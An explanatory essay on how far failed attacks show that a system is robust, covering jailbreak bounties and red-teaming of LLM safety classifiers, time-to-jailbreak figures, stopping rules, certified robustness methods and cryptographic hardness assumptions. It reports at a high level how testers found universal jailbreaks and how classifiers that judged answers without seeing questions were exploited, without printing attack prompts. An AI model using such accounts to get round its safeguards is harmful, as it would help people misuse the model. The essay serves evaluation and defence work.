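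In the third row, the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak after 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers working outside it found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Three of the four designs are therefore known to have had universal jailbreaks, and the bounty found them in two. That suggests a detection power of about 67%, at which a clean result would raise a 10% prior probability of robustness to 25%. But with only three cases, the 95% interval for the power runs from 9% to 99%. The production version also received fewer queries than any of the three.

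In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an automated attack that defeated classifiers of this kind.

### Time to the first success

If every system can eventually be broken, the time it takes is more informative than a pass or a fail. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022) describes how Redwood Research, a nonprofit, tried this measure on a classifier that was supposed to reject any story continuation in which somebody gets injured. Contractors wrote passages that the classifier wrongly accepted, and the team retrained it on them. The average time a contractor needed to find a new failure rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with a tool that helped them edit the text.

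Retraining made the classifier about twice as hard to fool, but people could still fool it in under an hour. Redwood later wrote that the project fell well short of its goal, a classifier with no failures that anyone could find. A pass-or-fail test would have been misleading, because with a ten-minute limit and no tool, most attempts would probably have failed even before the retraining.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives comparable figures for commercial chatbots. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Finding one that worked for biological misuse requests took an expert ten minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the other required a new method. The time to a first successful attack therefore measures a system's protection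 only until someone publishes that attack.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that a UK AISI team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours.

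The change from seven hours to six isn't evidence of a decline, because the first figure was for biology and the second for hacking, and developers defend some subjects much better than others. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's red teaming, gives a time of about ten minutes for some less protected requests. The time also varied between developers, from about 30 minutes for some recent models to five hours for others.

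These testers have advantages that most attackers lack. OpenAI has given UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without some of the guardrails, and the private reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so the team could test others separately. An outsider would probably take longer to find a jailbreak. But a failure by a team with this much access would be much stronger evidence of robustness than a failure by a crowd.

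Reports of discovery times can mislead by leaving out the people who never succeeded. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production version took its finder 30 hours, but all the red-teamers together spent 1,736. If discoveries come at a constant rate, T hours of work with k successes give:

$$\text{average time per success}\approx\frac{T}{k},\qquad\text{and if }k=0,\text{ at least about }\frac{T}{3}\text{ with 95\% confidence}$$

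For the production version, the average is about 1,700 hours of red-teaming per high-risk vulnerability. By the rule of three, the average per universal jailbreak is at least about 580 hours. Both figures apply only to people like those in the bounty, not to a specialist who can break a well-defended system in seven hours.

### When do developers stop?

A deadline ends the search for attacks regardless of how it is going, just as a fixed number of epochs ends a training run. In Anthropic's public trial, all four complete passes came in the last two days.

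A large search budget is also weak evidence of robustness if a different kind of search succeeds with far less. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's huge automated search for them.

Some tests end after a set amount of expert time. SC Media reports that the company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying and failing to create ransomware with Claude Opus 4.8, which was protected by the safeguards Anthropic built for Fable 5. That is longer than UK AISI needed to jailbreak the systems above, so the failure is some evidence that the safeguards are robust, but it covers only one team and one task.

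Organisers could also stop once testers find no new categories of failure. This resembles stopping a fuzzer when its coverage levels off, and it can go wrong in the same way. Testers can stop finding new categories because they aren't looking for them. In exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, and may have left harder subjects untested. The rule makes more sense if organisers assign testers to each subject.

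In 2026, UK AISI released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. It is well suited to measuring how often a known attack succeeds. It is less suitable for finding an attack that works, because trying a hundred variations of a useless attack will give a very stable estimate of zero.

Published accounts often omit the reason testing ended. Cunningham and colleagues report 1,736 hours but give no rule for stopping there. SC Media reports that a public bounty for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, totaled about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked on particular simple tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found none. Readers can't tell from a total alone whether the company chose it in advance or stopped at a convenient moment.

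Other tests of the same model measured something different. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests, with three judge models rechecking every apparent success. In the study, both models resisted most attacks but were more vulnerable than the overall averages suggest. This doesn't contradict the bounty's result, because the bounty was for attacks that work across many hacking tasks.

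Anthropic also runs a bounty that stays open after release. Researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne at any time, so the search can include methods that nobody had thought of at launch. But a developer can't use an open bounty to decide when to release a model, and also needs a way to judge which discoveries are serious enough to act on.

### How bad is a narrow jailbreak?

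A clean record on universal jailbreaks did not settle whether Fable 5's safeguards were robust, and the question caused a public dispute within weeks of the model's release. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken the model, while Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model from everyone to comply. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak.

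After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks, with five levels from "informational" to "critical". The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A narrow jailbreak can therefore still receive a severity level, and reviewers can raise that level if, for example, the jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software.

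The same jailbreak can have different scores at different times. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before the flaw was public, but today it would score zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A graded scale is better than pass or fail, but it lets developers choose the level at which they report a clean result. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Critical is the highest of five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below it, so the statement would still be true if there were jailbreaks one level down.

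### Is red teaming mainly for show?

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater". They examined six exercises, most of them run by companies. The goals were often vague, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and only half of the organisers published specific examples of what they found. Without a common reporting standard, outsiders had little way to tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one.

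The criticism applies well to an announcement that testers spent 1,000 hours and found nothing, if it doesn't say who the testers were or what would have counted as a success. It applies less well to exercises that found something. UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after testers showed that they were weak because they judged answers without seeing the questions, and the rate of high-risk discoveries fell by about half.

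OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are better evidence of progress against attacks OpenAI already knows about than of robustness to new ones.

Red teaming is therefore valuable when it is used to find faults, and the criticism that it is theatre is fairest when a developer presents a clean result as proof of robustness. According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks on GPT-5.6 that testers reported before release, and UK AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar attacks.

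## Can proof replace the search for attacks?

A developer can sometimes prove that no attack would succeed, rather than infer it from failed attacks. For an image classifier, a certificate is a proof that no allowed change to one particular image alters the classifier's answer. It rules out every attack on that image within the threat model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate.

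### Interval bound propagation

One way to build a certificate is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take a tiny classifier with two inputs and two neurons:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2),\qquad s=h_2-h_1+1$$

It accepts an input if the score s is above zero. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the neurons output 2 and 4, and the score is 3. Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.5:

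1. x₁ lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5.
2. x₁ − x₂ is at least 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 and at most 3.5 − 0.5 = 3, so h₁ lies between 1 and 3.
3. By the same reasoning, h₂ lies between 3 and 5.
4. The score is at least 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The score stays above zero, so no allowed change can make the classifier reject this input.

If the limit rises to 1, h₁ can be as high as 4 and h₂ as low as 2, and the guaranteed minimum score falls to 2 − 4 + 1 = −1. IBP can no longer certify the classifier, but there is still no successful attack, because the true minimum score is 1. IBP's bound is too low because it combines the highest h₁, which requires x₁ = 4, with the lowest h₂, which requires x₁ = 2, and x₁ can't be both. In this example IBP can certify any limit below 0.75, while the nearest error is 1.5 away, so a missing certificate doesn't show that a classifier is fragile.

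The ranges tend to widen with every layer, so developers usually train a network to keep them narrow. A related method, convex relaxation, bounds the network's behaviour with linear functions and typically gives tighter results.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any network. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the network gives most often. A small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. The winning answer can't change within this radius:

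$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower confidence bound on the winner's share of the vote, and p_B is an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. The radius limits the Euclidean size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

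The guarantee is statistical because the program can only sample the noise. Suppose all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.9, so other answers could still make up 0.69% of the vote, and the radius is 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.91, which is only 55% larger for 100 times as many copies. On average, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong. The rule of three is unreliable for red teaming, though.

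In randomized smoothing, the statistical inference is sound because the program draws the noise itself and the trials are independent. However, the certificate applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so the underlying network may still be easy to fool when it classifies a single copy.

### How wide is the gap between proofs and attacks?

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For the two models with provable defenses that Croce and Hein attacked, the bounds were at most 0.64 percentage points apart, so a stronger attack could have lowered the measured accuracy by no more than that.

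The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a much wider gap. It keeps 73.71% accuracy under the best known attack, but the leaderboard gives no certified lower bound. Its true robust accuracy is therefore proven only to lie between 0% and 73.71%, and any belief that it is near the top of that range depends on the attack's detection power.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) tested attacks on networks small enough to solve exactly. For each image, they compared the exact distance to the nearest error with the shortest distance found by any of seven attacks. The attack distance was 2.04% to 4.65% larger on average. With a gap this small, an evaluator would misjudge mainly the images whose nearest error lies just inside the limit. This is good evidence that a varied set of attacks can come close to the exact distance on small networks, but the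 result may not carry over to large ones, where exact solutions are impractical.

Running attacks on certified images also helps check the proof. If an attack within the certified radius succeeds, the proof or the code contains a mistake, or the certificate is one of smoothing's rare statistical errors.

### Finding attacks and preventing them

Complexity theory explains why certificates are loose. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are quick to check, though they may be hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables meets every condition on a list, with conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

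Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking ReLU networks, a common type whose neurons output zero instead of any negative number, is NP-hard. They show how to turn a 3-SAT problem into a network that an attacker can fool only by solving the problem. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether such a network can be fooled could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Training a network to be robust is harder still. The developer must determine whether any parameters keep the answer the same under every allowed change, while an attacker only has to determine whether one such change alters it. Marro and Lombardi prove that the developer's problem is hard for the complexity class Σ₂ᴾ, even for a single image. If a widely believed conjecture holds, even a machine that solved every NP problem instantly couldn't solve all cases of the developer's problem efficiently.

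These results are about the worst case. Marro and Lombardi built networks to suit the proof and didn't consider how likely training is to produce them. PGD can break an ordinary undefended network in seconds, so a developer can't cite NP-hardness as protection. Even 3-SAT is often manageable in practice. *How Hard, Really, is SAT?* (2016) describes how three experts used solvers for this kind of problem to settle a long-standing question in mathematics. The results also don't make robust training hopeless, since adversarial training has lasted for years.

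They do imply that, unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast method can correctly decide for every network whether it is robust. So a fast certifier that never gives a false guarantee must sometimes fail to certify a safe input, as IBP did when the limit was 1.

Marro and Lombardi think the difference in difficulty helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. They point out that logic problems with the developer's "for every" structure are much harder in practice than 3-SAT. This is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation. Most of the broken defences had been tested only against weak or badly adapted attacks, so they would have kept failing even without the difference in difficulty.

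They also describe a defence that reverses the asymmetry. Their proof of concept, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on each incoming image and flags the image if it finds a nearby one that gets a different answer. If someone has altered an image within the limit to change the classifier's answer, the original is nearby and has a different answer, so an exact search will always flag the altered image. Running the exact search is NP-hard, while defeating it with changes larger than the limit is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. If an ordinary attack such as PGD replaces the exact search, every flag is still correct, but an image may go unflagged because the search failed.

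### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

Their central objection is that people mistake a certificate for a guarantee of security, when it shows only that an answer is stable. A classifier that gives every image the same label would get a certificate for every image. An altered image can also have a certificate, so having one doesn't rule out tampering.

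This objection applies only when the certified radius of the received image is smaller than the largest change an attacker can make, which is common in practice. If the radius is at least that large, the original image must lie within it and would have received the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the error.

The threat models are also narrow. Most certificates cover only pixel changes up to a set size, so they are unlikely to cover a slightly rotated picture and don't cover a backdoor planted during training. A certificate for one measure of size can also be weak for another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a smoothing radius of 1.23 guarantees safety against changes to every pixel value only up to 1.23/√3072, or about 5.7/255, which is below the usual limit of 8/255. The radius of 1.91 covers 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 1.3/255 on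 a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

The computation required is another problem. Smoothing has to run the network many times for each image, although many processors can share the work. IBP usually needs only one pass, but it takes too much memory and time to be practical for large networks.

A correct proof can also be implemented incorrectly in code. Cullen and colleagues describe most certification software as far from ready for real use. They compare it with differential privacy, which offers mathematical guarantees about personal data. Researchers studying working differential privacy systems developed attacks that exploit how those systems round numbers.

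Cullen and colleagues consider two replies to their own argument. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this, but worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other safeguards. The second is that certification is still basic research for technical users, who can be expected to know its limits. They answer that less technical people will eventually rely on these systems and may misunderstand what the certificates cover.

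Neither side disputes the mathematics, so the disagreement is mostly about how developers describe their products. For the changes it covers, a certificate is much stronger evidence than a failed attack, but it is no evidence about other changes. Some of the practical problems look fixable. An annual competition already compares bound-propagation tools on shared code and hardware, and Cullen and colleagues want similar comparisons for other methods.

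### Proofs that rest on unsolved problems

Cryptographers also use proofs, but most of theirs are conditional. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a particular scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard. People believe it is hard largely because many experts have tried and failed to solve it.

Such a proof is still useful because researchers everywhere can attack one problem instead of dividing their effort among thousands of products, which should make them much more likely to find an attack if one exists. In a joint statement about recent discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) describe the principle as "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

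SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, had survived such attempts for years. It was designed to resist quantum computers and based on maps between elliptic curves. Its underlying scheme dated from 2011. In July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for new encryption standards. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one ordinary processor core.

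The attack used a theorem from 1997 about a different kind of geometric object. It also relied on extra information that SIKE revealed about its secret maps, so the general problem of finding such maps remained unsolved. The earlier searches had failed because few people knew both the scheme and the mathematics needed to break it, and more hours of the same work might not have fixed that.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

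A more widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was disproved in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced ETH in 1999. It is the hypothesis that, for some constant c > 0, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Researchers used it to argue that many other problems have no fast solution, although it isn't an encryption scheme's security assumption.

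Much of its support came from failed searches. Around 2024 the computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing four conjectures. He later published those reasons in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

| Conjecture | Reasons Gasarch gave | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP (some NP problems have no fast solution) | Many failed attempts, and a fast method for SAT would solve every NP problem | Open |
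| Finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n² steps | Many failed attempts | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
| Finding the shortest paths between all points in a network takes about n³ steps | Many failed attempts | False for whole-number distances: n^2.9995 is enough |
| ETH | Many failed attempts | False |

Gasarch also gave his own opinion of each conjecture, but for the three that were disproved, he regretted having no theorem like the one that supports P ≠ NP. This suggests that failed attempts to refute a conjecture are weaker evidence for it when there is no structural reason to believe it. But four conjectures are a small sample, and P ≠ NP is also harder to refute. A tiny improvement in the exponent was enough to disprove the second and third. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 2% smaller than n², ignoring constants.

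The refutation of ETH came from AI models. According to Anthropic's paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens in the process. A model at OpenAI independently found a similar result. OpenAI's version takes about this many steps, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly:

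$$2^{\,O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts ETH. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, that a stronger version called SETH is also false. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), he had written that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them soon, a forecast that held for ten years.

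Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement, so people could understand the idea but had missed it. Twenty-seven years of failed attempts had less power to detect it than they seemed to, perhaps because many researchers were using the same techniques. The two AI systems found their proofs at about the same time, which suggests that the result was fairly easy for such systems to find.

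The practical effect is very small. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow says the algorithm gives nothing new for some other well-known problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Results that depended on ETH have lost their support, but many of them may still be true.

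Marro and Lombardi's proof that attacking neural network classifiers is NP-hard doesn't need the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), so it still stands. But nobody can now combine their construction with ETH to argue that the worst networks take exponential time to attack.

### Assumptions that have lasted

The Unique Games Conjecture, one of Gasarch's favourite assumptions, concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. It is now a theorem, so belief in it no longer depends on failed searches.

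No one has proved that lattice problems are hard, but a serious new search has found no practical attack on them. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a grid point very close to the origin. NIST's new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are meant to resist quantum computers, depend on lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results that a Claude model had found. One describes a new quantum attack, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a panel of cryptographers estimated it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even against the standards' lowest security levels. The panel found no new attack for ordinary computers. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

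This result is more informative because the same companies' models have succeeded against other targets. Anthropic and OpenAI say their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these don't affect NIST's new standards. These findings serve as an informal positive control, since they show that such a search can find real weaknesses. The control is rough because the companies are withholding their methods, and outsiders can't tell how hard the models searched for attacks on lattices. The panel also expects researchers to improve the quantum attack.

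We can't yet say which older schemes have survived. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to US agencies, the newly found weaknesses pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies haven't named the affected algorithms. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) describes one cryptographer's guess that they include the 256-bit elliptic curves common in web browsers. The guess is based on the list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency wants operators to look for.

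Developers can reduce their dependence on any single assumption by combining several. The panel recommends using schemes with different mathematical foundations, and browsers already pair ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve method. An eavesdropper has to break both to read a recorded connection. The pairing protects against an unexpected break like SIKE's in one branch of mathematics, but not against a searcher that makes breakthroughs in both.
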